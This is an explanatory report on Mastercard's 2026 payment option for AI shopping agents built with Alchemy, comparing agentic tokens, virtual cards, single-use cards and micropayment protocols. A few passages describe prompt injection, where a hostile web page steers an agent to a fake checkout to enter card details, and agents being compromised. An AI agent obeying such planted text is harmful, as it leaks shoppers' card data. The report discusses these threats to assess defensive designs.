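# The Mastercard and Alchemy Payment Option for AI Agents

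## What was launched in September 2026, and how a card payment works

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. An agent asked for a desk lamp under $60 can search several stores, compare what they stock and go through the checkout. A payment that an agent starts on behalf of a person or a business is an agentic payment. Card companies spent much of 2025 and 2026 building ways for agents to pay from ordinary card accounts, and on September 17, 2026, the company Alchemy said it had partnered with Mastercard on one of them.

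Alchemy announced the partnership in a post on the social platform X. *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026), a news item from the payments trade site PYMNTS, cites the post for the partnership and for Mastercard's plan to roll out the payment option that week. Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026), published in Fortune magazine the next day, a Thursday, reported that Mastercard had rolled out the option that day. According to the Fortune article, a cardholder gives an agent a virtual card (a card number with no physical card), and the agent can then buy things online without checking in before each purchase.

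According to Sataua, the cardholder can limit how much the agent spends, restrict which retailers it buys from, and require it to get approval before checkout. Mastercard's option is new mainly because the cardholder can choose not to require that approval. Meta's shopping agent Muse already finds products and works through the checkout, but it leaves the final approval to the user.

The two reports almost certainly describe the same product, but neither confirms it. Sataua mentions Alchemy only as a partner of Visa, Mastercard's rival, and never connects it with the Thursday launch. The evidence for the link is the date and the similarity of the two descriptions, and it would be odd for Mastercard to release two unrelated ways for agents to pay in one week. Still, Mastercard may have launched a general option of which Alchemy supplies one version, in which case the controls described in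 the Fortune article could come from Mastercard, Alchemy, or both.

Mastercard seems to have done little to publicize the launch. Its Irish newsroom's press list has entries for September 15 and September 23, 2026, but none for September 17. This is weak evidence, since a regional list can leave out an American release. But Sataua's article also links to a product page rather than a press release. That page is for Agent Pay, Mastercard's program for purchases by AI agents, which dates from April 2025.

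Mastercard and Alchemy do not appear to have disclosed which countries the option works in, which cards qualify, what the fees are and who pays them, or how the two companies divide the work. The last omission is the biggest obstacle to understanding the product. Alchemy might create the virtual cards, connect agents to cards that banks create, or supply only the software tools that developers use to request a card. Its role determines what kind of business it is and how much responsibility it bears when something goes wrong.

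### The two companies

Mastercard, based in Purchase, New York, runs a card network. It carries messages between the shopper's bank and the merchant's bank and sets the rules that both follow. It does not lend to cardholders, and the banks named on the cards decide who gets one. Mastercard brings wide reach to a partnership of this kind. In the press release that introduced Agent Pay, Mastercard (2025) said it operated in more than 200 countries and territories and promised that agents would be able to pay at millions of merchants that already sell online.

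Alchemy, a San Francisco company, sells apps a reliable connection to blockchains, along with related tools. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together, and an app must connect to those computers to read from the ledger or write to it. The Block's *Alchemy unveils Visa-powered virtual payment card for AI agents* repeats the nickname "AWS of web3", which compares Alchemy to Amazon's cloud computing business ("web3" is a loose name for blockchain-based apps). The article also describes Alchemy's founder, Nikil Viswanathan, as a longtime promoter of the idea that cryptocurrency suits AI agents better than it suits people.

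Alchemy probably chose to work with a card network, despite that idea, because most stores take cards and few take cryptocurrency. It had already acted on this in June 2026 with AgentCard, its payment and identity product for agents, which pays with a Visa credential by default and uses cryptocurrency only where a merchant supports it. With the Mastercard partnership, Alchemy had arrangements with both big card networks within about three months.

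PYMNTS identifies Mastercard's partner in the September launch as the provider of blockchain infrastructure for apps and AI agents, which is the San Francisco company Alchemy. Alchemy Pay is an unrelated company, based in Singapore, that converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back. Guavy's *Mastercard Partners with Alchemy Pay to Foster Blockchain-Based Payment Solutions* reports that Alchemy Pay joined Mastercard's Crypto Partner Program, a group of more than 85 cryptocurrency companies, payment providers and financial institutions. Alchemy Pay also offers a crypto card program that runs on both the Visa and Mastercard networks, so headlines about it and Mastercard can be mistaken for news of the September launch.

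### A $50 purchase from start to finish

The September option uses the ordinary card system, and the way that system handles a payment determines most of what the option can and cannot do. Suppose a person buys a $50 lamp from an online store with a Mastercard credit card, without using an agent.

The payments industry describes a card sale like this one with the four-party model. The shopper is the cardholder, and the merchant sells the lamp. The acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. The issuer is the bank or company that provided the shopper's card. The model doesn't count the network that connects the acquirer and the issuer as a party.

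At the checkout, the shopper types in the card number, expiry date and three-digit security code. The merchant's payment software sends these to the acquirer, which puts together a request containing the card details, the amount, an identifier for the merchant, a code for the merchant's line of business, and a note that the sale took place online. The request usually does not include a description of the lamp. The acquirer sends the request to Mastercard's network, which uses the first digits of the card number to identify the issuer and forwards the request there.

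The issuer then decides whether to approve or decline the purchase, a step called authorization. Its software checks that the account is open, that the shopper has at least $50 of credit left, that the security code matches, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. It also applies any limits specific to that card. If the purchase looks unusual, the issuer may first ask the shopper to confirm it, often with a code sent to a phone or a tap in the bank's app. The answer travels back along the same route, and the whole exchange takes a few seconds.

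The issuer has set aside $50 of the shopper's credit, which appears in the banking app as a pending charge, but no money has moved yet. When the merchant ships the lamp, it tells the acquirer to collect the payment, and the acquirer submits the final amount to the network. In this stage, called clearing, the network calculates what each bank owes the others for the day's transactions. Settlement follows, usually within a day or two, when the issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer credits the merchant.

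The merchant gets less than $50. Fees vary widely by country and type of card, but suppose the merchant's total fee is 2.5 percent, or $1.25. The issuer might keep 90 cents and send the acquirer $49.10. The acquirer then keeps the other 35 cents and credits the merchant with $48.75, while the network bills both banks for its services. Some weeks later, the shopper pays the issuer the full $50. If the lamp never arrives, the shopper can dispute the charge, and the issuer can pull the money back along the same chain in a process called a chargeback.

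None of these steps needs a person at the keyboard. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, describes the simplest way for a store to accept agents, which is to let them browse the site and fill in its forms as people do. The acquirer, network and issuer can then process the payment exactly as they did for the lamp. This is a large part of why card companies could move into agentic payments faster than firms that have to persuade merchants to install something new.

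The same sequence suggests where the card system would allow the three controls to operate. The authorization request includes the amount and the merchant, so an issuer can enforce a spending limit or a list of permitted retailers by declining whatever falls outside it. An approval step requires somebody to reach the shopper and wait for an answer, ideally before the agent submits the order. The request doesn't describe the lamp, so no check on the request alone will catch an agent that buys the wrong lamp from the right store for the right price. Sataua does not report who enforces the controls in Mastercard's option, so Mastercard may have built them differently.

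### Virtual cards and payment tokens

A shopper could skip all of this by pasting an ordinary card number into a chat with an agent, but that is a bad idea because the number, expiry date and security code are often all that anyone needs to buy something online. Whoever holds them can try to spend up to the shopper's full credit limit at any store that takes the card. The issuer may well ask for confirmation of an unusual charge, but it lets many purchases through without asking.

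An agent is a poor place to keep a card number. To shop, it has to read web pages that strangers wrote, and a hostile page can contain text meant to steer the agent, for example to a fake checkout where it enters the card details. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The number may also end up in the saved conversation, in the logs of the company that runs the agent, or with an outside service that the agent calls. A theft from any of these looks to the issuer like a theft of the card itself. The issuer usually cancels the card, and the shopper then has to update every subscription and store account that used the old number.

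A less dramatic problem is that when an agent pays with the shopper's own card number, the authorization request looks as if the shopper made the purchase. If the agent orders four lamps and the shopper disputes three of them, the issuer has little information for judging the dispute.

A virtual card reduces the first problem. The issuer creates a new card number, links it to the shopper's existing account and sets limits on it. When a payment request arrives with that number, the issuer's software looks up the account, checks the limits, and approves or declines the request. If the shopper gives an agent a virtual card with a total limit of $60, the agent can buy the $50 lamp. If a thief copies the number the next day and tries to spend $500, the payment is declined, and the most that anyone can take is the remaining $10. The shopper can cancel the number without affecting the main card.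 But within its limits, a virtual card works for anyone who has the number, so a thief who uses it before the agent does could take the whole $60.

A payment token addresses that remaining weakness. It is also a substitute for a card number, but it works only under set conditions, such as on one phone or at one merchant. The card network usually keeps a protected table that matches each token to the real number, and the merchant and the acquirer handle only the token. When the network receives the token, its software checks that the conditions are met, looks up the real number and forwards the request to the issuer. A thief who copies a token that works only at the lamp store can't use it to buy a television somewhere else. People already pay this way with their phones at shop counters, and Mastercard presented Agent Pay as an extension of the same technology.

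Agent Pay's own version, the agentic token, works only for one registered agent acting within the cardholder's permissions. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a guide from another payments company, stresses that the agent never touches the underlying card number. Mastercard says the token also helps with record-keeping, because cardholders can tell which agent acted for them and where it bought the goods. For the four lamps, that record would at least show who ordered them.

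### From Agent Pay to the September launch

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on April 29, 2025, naming Microsoft as the first AI company it would work with and IBM as a partner for business purchases. The rules it set out then still describe the program. Agents must register and pass verification before they can pay, consumers decide what an agent may buy, and everyone involved, from the merchant to the issuer, should be able to recognize that an agent made the purchase. In one example from the announcement, an agent helps a woman choose and buy outfits for her thirtieth birthday party. In another, a small textile business's agent pays a foreign supplier with a "virtual corporate card token", so the program included the idea of something like a virtual card for agents from the start.

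Mastercard introduced the live service in stages over the following months. On September 10, 2025, Mastercard (2025) said that all of its US cardholders would have access to the program by the holiday season, starting with Citi and U.S. Bank customers. On an October 30 earnings call, chief executive Michael Miebach told analysts that the network's first agentic transaction had taken place "this quarter", according to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication on online retail. He could have meant the July-to-September quarter, which a late-October call would normally cover, or the quarter that had just begun. Miebach also said that Citi and U.S. Bank customers could already use Agent Pay and that other US issuers would follow in November. According to Eco, the US rollout finished in November 2025, which fits Miebach's schedule.

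Expansion abroad was to start early in 2026. Mastercard (2025) announced on December 3 that issuers in Latin America and the Caribbean would be ready by February. On June 10, 2026, Mastercard (2026) introduced Agent Pay for Machines, a separate service for frequent and very small payments between software systems. More than 30 companies backed it at launch, including Stripe, Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Alchemy is not among the dozen named in the release's subheading, and it launched AgentCard with Visa that month. On September 9, eight days before the Alchemy announcement, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Connect, which helps merchants build shopping experiences for agents and make their products easier for agents to find.

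If every US cardholder had access to Agent Pay by the end of 2025, it is unclear what the September 2026 launch added. It was probably the part that a shopper handles directly. The 2025 rollout prepared the cards, but cardholders still needed a shopping service connected to the program, and Mastercard's September 2025 announcement pointed to specialist firms such as PayOS, Firmly.AI and Basis Theory for that connection. An option that lets people give an agent a virtual card themselves would remove some of that dependence. This reading fits Sataua's description and the kind of work Alchemy had just done for AgentCard, but neither Mastercard nor Alchemy has confirmed it in the published coverage. It is also unclear from the phrase "virtual card" whether the agent receives a card number to type into a checkout form or an agentic token.

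## The card number or token an agent pays with

Under Agent Pay, an agent pays with an agentic token instead of the shopper's card number. Most of the program is rules about who may request a token and what the token can pay for. Mastercard has published these rules in pieces. The fullest account of the steps comes from Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses and connects developers to both Mastercard's program and Visa's. Several of its examples use Visa cards, so small details may differ for a Mastercard.

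### From registration to revocation

Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy the $50 lamp and will let it spend up to $60. Before the shopper does anything, the agent's operator has to register it, using only data about the agent and the operator. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, explains that Mastercard verifies each agent and gives it a unique identity before it can use tokens. According to Mastercard's guide for merchants, an agent passes certification only if it confirms who the shopper is, gets explicit permission to buy, keeps away from raw card data, and records exactly what the shopper asked for, including quantities. The agent's operator also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and files the public one with Mastercard, so that merchants can later check the agent's signature.

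A developer can avoid some of this work by going through an intermediary such as Basis Theory, which has the agreements with the card networks and is registered as a "token requestor", a company that may ask a network for tokens. Mastercard's guide says that OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, which people run on their own computers, will carry no network credentials, and it advises merchants to treat them like any other online customer. These agents can still shop, but they presumably have to pay with something other than an agentic token.

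Next, the shopper links a card. The agent's app sends an enrollment request, which in Basis Theory's version contains a reference to the stored card, the shopper's email address, a customer ID, the country and language, and the IDs of the agents that may use the card. The app gets back a record to show the shopper, and the sample in Basis Theory's *Agentic Payments Implementation* includes the card's last four digits, its expiry date, the bank's name and a picture of the card. The real number stays with Basis Theory, a specialist storage company, so the shopper is trusting that company with it instead of the agent.

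The shopper also has to prove the card is theirs. For a Mastercard, this happens on a page Mastercard hosts, and the agent's developer doesn't run the check. The card networks use either a one-time code or a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the shopper's phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A bank can also set up a Mastercard passkey inside its own app. In that case, the bank shows the cardholder the terms and collects consent, and Mastercard keeps the consent record for audits.

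After linking a card, the shopper must still set permissions before the agent can spend anything. Basis Theory groups these permissions into "allowances", each with its own merchant, amount and expiry date. The lamp allowance might cover $60 at one named store for the next seven days, while a separate allowance on the same card covers groceries. The shopper approves each allowance with a passkey or code, and Basis Theory stresses that this doesn't give the agent open-ended access to the card. This suggests that the shopper could consent once to an allowance and the agent could then buy within it without checking in before each purchase.

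When the agent is ready to pay, the app requests a token. The sample request in Basis Theory's *Payment Credentials* specifies an amount ($25), a currency and the form of credential the agent needs. If the request specifies the "card" form, the network issues a token that looks like a card number, along with the token's own expiry date and a three-digit security code that works only once. Depending on the permissions, Mastercard can limit the token to a single purchase, a single merchant or a short period.

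The agent types these details into the store's ordinary checkout form, which accepts them as a card number. Fourez calls a credential in this format a Dynamic Token Verification Code. Very Good Security, another company that handles card data, uses nearly the same name for only the part that replaces the three-digit security code. The store's payment processor passes the token to Mastercard, and from there the payment works like any other token payment.

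A registered agent can log in to a shopper's account at a store, but it may not pay with the card saved there. Mastercard says the issuer would then have no way to recognize the purchase as an agent's. The guide relies on agents to follow this rule and has no enforcement step for merchants, so the rule probably won't stop an unregistered agent from using the saved card.

Mastercard's public documents cover granting access in much more detail than revoking it. Each token is bound to one agent's identity, as Eco notes, so a shopper should be able to cut off one agent without affecting the card or any other agent. This is an inference from the design, and the process may work differently in practice. An allowance also lapses on its expiry date. Neither revocation nor expiry undoes an order that the issuer has already approved, so a shopper who revokes access after the agent has bought the wrong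 lamp still has to return the lamp.

In May 2026, about six months after the US rollout finished, Basis Theory still offered Agent Pay only through a limited waitlist, although it fully supported Visa's program. A cardholder could therefore have an eligible card but few places to use it with an agent.

### Mercury's agent cards

Agents can also pay over Mastercard's network without an agentic token. Mercury, a financial technology company that provides banking services to businesses, gives them a card number instead. According to *Agent cards*, a Mercury help page, a person creates a virtual card in Mercury's app, ticks a box marked "Agent" and sets a daily, weekly or monthly spending limit. The agent then gets the card's number, expiry date and security code through Mercury's programming interface and can enter them at any online store that takes Mastercard. Two partner banks issue the cards,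 Column for debit and Patriot Bank for credit.

Mercury doesn't ask customers to register their agents with anyone. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's models or something they built themselves, and Mercury compares this to a bank not managing its customers' web browsers. The design's biggest advantage is probably that it works with any agent and needs no cooperation from the merchant.

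Mercury limits what an agent can do to the account so that a malfunctioning agent can't give itself more money. Only a person can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and the agent can't read the number of any other card. An agent can create an ordinary virtual card through the programming interface, but it can't see that card's number, so it can't enter it at a checkout.

They do less to protect the number itself. An outside company stores the card details in a secure vault until the agent asks for them. Mercury warns that the details are then held wherever the agent runs, including on the systems of the AI company that supplies the model.

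### Single-use cards and Stripe's options

A single-use card deals with that exposure because its number stops working after one purchase. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, describes a live demonstration in which the presenter showed the audience a one-time card number and joked that they were free to steal it. The reasoning is that an AI model will probably see the number anyway, so making it useless after the purchase is better than trying to hide it.

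The payments company Stripe offers this design along with two others. Businesses use its Issuing product to create cards for themselves or their users. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the choice depends mainly on the checkout. If the agent has to fill in a form on a website, it retrieves the details of a virtual card, and Stripe suggests a single-use card for one-off purchases. If the seller's software can take payment directly from the agent's software, the developer converts the card into a Shared Payment Token, Stripe's own kind of token, which is issued for a particular seller. Visa or Mastercard can also create an agentic token from a Stripe card, but Stripe doesn't give this option a separate checkout path.

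All of Stripe's options start from a Stripe card. A company can therefore use a virtual card and an agentic token together, by creating the card and then having Mastercard issue a token for it. Stripe is also more permissive than Mercury about who creates the cards, since some customers can ask an agent to do it.

Single-use cards have practical drawbacks. The buyer in the WorkOS demonstration set out to buy an OpenAI subscription, which renews. The one-time card can pay for the first month, but the next charge would presumably fail. If a store splits an order into two shipments and requests two payments, the second could fail too. Making a new card for every purchase also adds a small cost, which CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, puts at 10 cents per virtual card from Stripe.

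### Theft, visibility and rewards

The designs differ most in what happens after a theft, what the issuer can see, and whether the shopper keeps the benefits of an existing card.

| | Reusable virtual card number | Agentic token | Single-use card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief could do | Spend up to the limit at most online stores | Very little outside the permitted merchant, amount and period | Make one purchase, if the agent hasn't paid yet |
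| Whether the issuer can see that an agent is paying | Only if it created the number for an agent | Yes | Only if it created the card for an agent |
| Whether rewards and credit line carry over | Only from the account behind the number | Yes, from the shopper's existing card | Often not, if the card draws on a prepaid balance |

If a card number is reusable, how often its spending limit resets matters as much as the limit itself. If a business gives an agent a Mercury card with a $500 weekly limit, a thief who copies the number can take $500 each week until somebody notices and freezes the card. Mercury lets customers restrict which internet addresses can request the card's details, but this doesn't protect a number that has already leaked.

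Agentic tokens are much safer, though Mastercard overstates their safety when it tells merchants that "even a compromised agent yields no usable payment data". The token has to work in an ordinary checkout form, so a thief who copies a fresh token and its unused security code might be able to spend it before the agent does, at least at the permitted store. Someone who takes control of the agent doesn't need to steal the token, because the agent can already buy things within its permissions.

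A single-use card protects well against someone who finds the number later, for example in a chat log. It is weaker against a fake store, because a thief whose web page tricks the agent into entering an unused card number can still use it once. A cap on the amount limits the loss, and restricting the card to one merchant should prevent it. According to CoinGecko, Stripe's single-use cards can have either restriction.

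The agentic token has a clear advantage in identifying agent payments because it marks them as such, whichever bank issued the card. Mercury can also identify these payments because it labels its agent cards, but a bank has no such label when a customer pastes an ordinary virtual card number into a chat. Mercury's label shows only that the number was meant for an agent, not whether the agent or a thief entered it, although Mercury's records of when the agent requested the details might help. Stripe lets a developer attach an agent ID and an order number to a card, and both appear with every authorization request for the developer to check.

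It isn't yet clear how much this visibility helps. In *Mastercard x Checkout*, an interview published by the payment processor Checkout.com, Fourez hoped that the extra data would bring fraud below its level in ordinary digital payments. That is plausible, but an issuer has to learn what normal agent purchases look like before it can spot abnormal ones.

Shoppers are most likely to notice a difference in their rewards. An agentic token stands for a card the shopper already has, so a purchase draws on the same credit line and earns the same points. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to pay this way because it preserves shoppers' preferences and rewards. Banks also have an interest in these tokens, because a shopper who moves spending to a new agent card is no longer using the old one.

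Mercury's debit and credit cards for agents draw on the company's Mercury account and presumably earn whatever that account normally earns. A customer can't use them to collect points on another bank's travel card. According to CoinGecko, Stripe's agent cards draw on a prepaid balance, so an agent that needs to book a $900 flight needs $900 in the account first. That requirement comes from how Stripe funds its cards. A bank could create a single-use number for one of its own credit cards, and the agent could then spend on that card's credit line.

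### Which design the September option uses

Mastercard's documents suggest that the agent pays with an agentic token, but they don't confirm it. Sataua's report of a "virtual card" links to the Agent Pay product page. In August 2026, that page stated that only registered agents can transact and that Mastercard's network tokens make them traceable. According to the merchant guide, every verified agent in the program uses tokens by default. But the August text predates the launch, so it can describe only the wider program.

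One news report, *Mastercard da un nuevo paso para que la IA pueda comprar* (2026) from the Argentine business news site iProUP, says the option uses agentic tokens to check each purchase against the shopper's instructions. It also describes the Alchemy partnership and the option to skip approvals as a single launch, which adds some support for the view that they are the same product. However, iProUP gives no source for the detail about tokens, and its reporter may have taken it from general descriptions of Agent Pay.

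The main reason for doubt is that Mastercard has a separate virtual card number business. Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Tweaks Virtual Card Program* (2026) identifies the platform as Mastercard In Control and reports that Mastercard improved its card controls in July, two months before the launch. An option built on In Control would literally be a "virtual card". However, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enhances Virtual Cards to Streamline B2B Spend* (2026) presents those improvements as a service for business spending, while Alchemy announced a way to pay for everyday purchases.

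The two descriptions may also both be right. Basis Theory calls the card-format version of an agentic token a "virtual card credential", and a reporter who saw its number, expiry date and security code could reasonably call it a virtual card. Alchemy's AgentCard has also been described both ways. AgentMail, which supplies email addresses for it, describes the product as one-time-use credit cards, while Alchemy's announcement, reproduced in SalesTechStar's *Alchemy Introduces AgentCard, a Payments and Identity Platform for AI Agents*, refers to Visa tokens. The September option most likely gives the agent an agentic token in the form of a virtual card.

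If so, a shopper can keep using an existing Mastercard, with its rewards and credit line, and the bank can see that an agent is paying. The shopper would have to choose a registered agent, or one that reaches the network through a registered company. Alchemy could be that company, much as Basis Theory is for its own customers.

If the option instead uses an ordinary virtual card number, it could work with almost any agent, including one run at home. The shopper would depend much more on the spending limits, because anyone who copied the number could spend up to them. Rewards would depend on who issues the number. A shopper's own bank could link it to an existing credit card, but a new issuer working with Alchemy would probably need the shopper to open or fund a separate account.

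A shopper could probably tell from the setup process which design the option uses. Agent Pay should send the shopper to a Mastercard page to confirm the card with a passkey or code, and it should refuse to issue a token to an unregistered agent. If the option instead displays a card number that the shopper can paste into any agent, it is probably closer to Mercury's design.

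## What Alchemy supplies, and how very small payments differ

When Alchemy announced the Mastercard partnership, it had been offering AgentCard with Visa for about three months. AgentCard doesn't show what Alchemy built with Mastercard, but it is the best guide to the kind of work Alchemy does and what it could have contributed to the September option.

### What AgentCard gives an agent

A developer who wants an agent to shop normally has to get a payment method, an email account and perhaps a phone number, each from a different company. With AgentCard, the developer sends one request to Alchemy's programming interface (API). According to the June 2026 announcement that SalesTechStar reproduced, setup takes less than a minute and gives the agent a Visa payment token, an email address, a phone number and a crypto wallet. The agent can run on a model from any AI company.

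The Visa token is for ordinary stores. It comes through Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's counterpart to Agent Pay, and like an agentic token, it charges a card the shopper already has. The bank that issued the card presumably still approves or declines each purchase, so Alchemy can offer the product without issuing cards or lending money.

The email address and phone number let the agent handle the steps around a purchase. Many stores require an email address to place an order, and many websites send new customers a code before opening an account. An agent with its own inbox can receive the code and continue. The obvious alternative, giving the agent access to the shopper's personal inbox, would expose years of private mail.

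Under this arrangement, however, a store that texts a code to check for a real person will reach the agent's number instead, and a notice about a delayed lamp may go to an inbox that the shopper never opens. But the bank would presumably send its own security codes to the number it has on file for the cardholder, so having a phone number shouldn't let the agent approve its own card payments.

The crypto wallet holds the keys that control money on a blockchain. An agent can use it to pay sellers that take stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Someone has to fund the wallet first, whereas the Visa token can draw on a credit line.

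### How AgentCard picks a way to pay

Alchemy calls the software that chooses between these methods a routing layer. It uses card tokens by default, with crypto as an option. It also supports agent payment protocols, which are shared rules that let an agent's software and a seller's software agree on a payment without a checkout page. The Block names two, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol. If a seller supports no such protocol, the routing layer falls back to a single-use token.

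If the store selling the $50 lamp has only a checkout form, the agent fills it in with a token that works once. The agent can pay from the wallet for something like a weather forecast from a company that charges one cent through x402.

It is harder to predict which payment method AgentCard would use at a store that takes both cards and crypto. In its announcement, Alchemy promises the "best available payment rail" (a rail is a system for moving money) but doesn't define "best". A stablecoin might be cheapest for the store, but a shopper who paid with one would probably give up reward points and the right to a chargeback. The default suggests that AgentCard would use the card, though Alchemy doesn't specify whether the shopper can insist on it.

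Alchemy also promises that AgentCard will move to newer payment methods automatically as more merchants adopt them. Developers won't have to rebuild anything, but an agent could pay the same store by card in June and by stablecoin in December, with different protections, even though nobody changed a setting.

Alchemy also has a product for sellers, called AgentPay, which is separate from Mastercard's Agent Pay. Alchemy's *Introducing AgentPay* describes a service that translates between payment protocols, so that a business doesn't have to support each one separately. The business registers the web address where its software takes requests, sets its prices and gets a new address to give to agents. When an agent tries to pay there, AgentPay detects which protocol the agent is using and translates it. According to PYMNTS's *Alchemy Teams With Visa on AI Agent Payment Stack* (2026), AgentPay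 came out a little more than two months before the Visa integration.

AgentPay doesn't hold the money, check the payments or settle them. AgentCard relies on Visa's tokens and, it seems, on the shopper's own bank. In both products, Alchemy connects payment systems that other companies run, and it probably does the same for Mastercard.

### Whether the Mastercard option is AgentCard

The simplest explanation of the September partnership is that Alchemy extended AgentCard to Mastercard cards. AgentCard's co-creator, Flor Ronsmans De Vry, said in June that the next step was to give developers every payment rail an agent might need, and Mastercard, as the other big card network, is an obvious one to add. Alchemy had also promoted AgentCard for groceries, vacations and subscriptions, which fits the "everyday" purchases in the September announcement.

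However, neither company has confirmed this. PYMNTS reports that the partners worked on an "agentic payment option" and doesn't call it AgentCard. It also reports that Mastercard would roll the option out, whereas Alchemy launched AgentCard itself. Alchemy might instead be connecting developers to Agent Pay through a new product, or helping merchants accept the payments through AgentPay. An extension of AgentCard is the most likely of the three, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

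Alchemy's product, which PYMNTS links to agentcard.ai, is easy to confuse with a similarly named debit card for AI agents. That card is sold by Agentcard, a startup at agentcard.sh. The startup accelerator Y Combinator lists the company and names Karen Serfaty and Felipe Abello as its founders. The startup's documentation, *Agentcard*, includes Mastercard in a list of card networks that it works with, so anyone who mistook that page for Alchemy's would think it settled the question.

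Alchemy's other known tie to Mastercard is through Agent Pay for Machines, a service for very small payments. Mastercard announced it on June 10, eight days before Alchemy launched AgentCard's integration with Visa, and included Alchemy in the full list of first participants. The service is a poor match for a virtual card that buys household goods.

### Why cards suit a lamp and not a one-cent forecast

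Many online merchants pay their payment company a percentage of each sale plus a fixed amount. Suppose the charge is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. (The earlier lamp example used a flat 2.5 percent to keep the split between the banks simple.) On a $50 purchase, the merchant pays $1.45 plus 30 cents, or $1.75. The percentage on a one-cent purchase is almost nothing, but the merchant still owes the 30 cents.

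| Price | Fee at 2.9% plus $0.30 | Fee compared with the price |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $1.75 | 3.5 percent |
| $1.87 | about $0.35 | 19 percent |
| $0.27 | about $0.31 | 114 percent |
| $0.01 | about $0.30 | about 30 times the price |

At these rates, a merchant loses money on anything priced below about 31 cents, before counting the cost of the product. The two middle prices are examples from the Fortune article *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026). The article attributes online sellers' and financial networks' reluctance to handle such payments partly to processing costs.

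The fixed charge exists because much of the work is the same for every payment. The acquirer, network and issuer exchange the same messages and run the same kinds of checks for a one-cent payment as for a $50 one. If the buyer disputes the payment, someone has to handle the case, and a few minutes of their time costs far more than one cent.

Card payments can also be too slow. A two-second wait for a bank's approval doesn't bother someone buying a lamp, but an agent that buys 1,000 pieces of data one after another would spend more than half an hour waiting.

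Websites have usually avoided these problems by selling subscriptions or prepaid credit, which turn many small sales into one large one. That works for a person who reads the same newspaper every day, but not for an agent that needs one article from each of 200 newspapers and will never return to most of them.

For the lamp, however, $1.75 buys quite a lot. The merchant can sell to nearly everyone with a card, and the shopper gets weeks of credit and a way to recover the money if the lamp never arrives. Most of the everyday purchases that Alchemy and Mastercard have in mind are more like the lamp than the forecast.

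### x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

x402 takes its name from a code in the web's basic communication rules, HTTP. A server that can't find a page returns code 404, and the designers of HTTP reserved code 402 for "payment required". It went almost unused until Coinbase built a protocol around it. An agent asks a website for a forecast, and the site replies with code 402, a price and the kinds of payment it takes. The agent sends the request again with a signed payment attached, and the site checks the payment and returns the forecast. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller or a checkout page. The protocol is open for anyone to use, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects, now hosts it.

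The Machine Payments Protocol does much the same job. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Stripe developed it with Tempo, a blockchain project, while The Block's *Mastercard unveils Agent Pay for Machines to support autonomous AI transactions* credits Tempo alone. An agent can pay through the protocol with cryptocurrency or with one of Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, which draw on a card. Tempo has said it is working with Mastercard to make the protocol compatible with Agent Pay for Machines, with Tempo settling payments in stablecoins.

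Neither protocol makes small payments cheap by itself, because the cost depends on how the money moves after the two sides agree on a price. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, described x402 to Roberts as a messaging language that works for credit cards, debit cards or stablecoins. If an agent and a website agree on a one-cent price through x402 and then settle it as a separate card payment, the website still owes the 30 cents.

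Stablecoins are useful at that point. An agent can send them from its own wallet to the seller's without going through an acquirer, a card network and an issuer. The blockchain charges a fee to record the transfer, but on some blockchains this is a small fraction of a cent. Because the token keeps the value of a dollar, the seller can charge one cent without worrying that the payment will lose value.

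The savings come partly from leaving out services that card fees pay for. A stablecoin transfer provides no credit, and the sender usually can't reverse it. Hardly anyone would care about this when buying a one-cent forecast, but a shopper whose airline cancels a $900 flight would probably wish they had paid by card.

The internet company Cloudflare is testing this kind of payment. It announced wallets for agents in August 2026. According to Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, Cloudflare's system for paid access used to cover only crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, but now covers any software and any resource. On September 30, Cloudflare opened a test of its Monetization Gateway, which charges an agent a small fee each time it uses an online service. Agents pay in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle,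 and only selected buyers and sellers in the United States can take part, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names the financial social network Stocktwits among the first sellers. Sellers offer services such as the use of AI models and software tools, which suit a system without shipping or returns.

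It is hard to tell how much money moves this way. Polygon's *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines* (2026) counts more than 15.5 million x402 payments on its own blockchain by June 2026, or 95 percent of the total. Polygon benefits from reporting heavy use, and the number of payments is a poor guide to their value. At one cent each, 15.5 million payments would total $155,000.

### Agent Pay for Machines

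Mastercard's service for small payments uses a mixture of these methods and adds a card company's permissions and guarantees. Each agent gets a credential that other participants can recognize. The business behind the agent sets permissions and spending limits, which software enforces. The agent can then transact with verified sellers. Payments settle by card, bank account or stablecoin, and Mastercard guarantees the settlement.

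Mastercard's product page *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. The shop's agent finds companies that sell photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit and choosing whether to fund it with a card, a credit facility or a stablecoin wallet. A smart contract, a small program that runs on a blockchain, records the approval.

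The agent then pays with what Mastercard calls verifiable vouchers, which are probably best understood as signed promises to pay. A seller can check a voucher's signature almost instantly, without waiting for a bank to authorize the payment or for a blockchain to record it. Later, the seller submits its vouchers together and receives a single payment for the total, in ordinary money or stablecoins, whichever it prefers.

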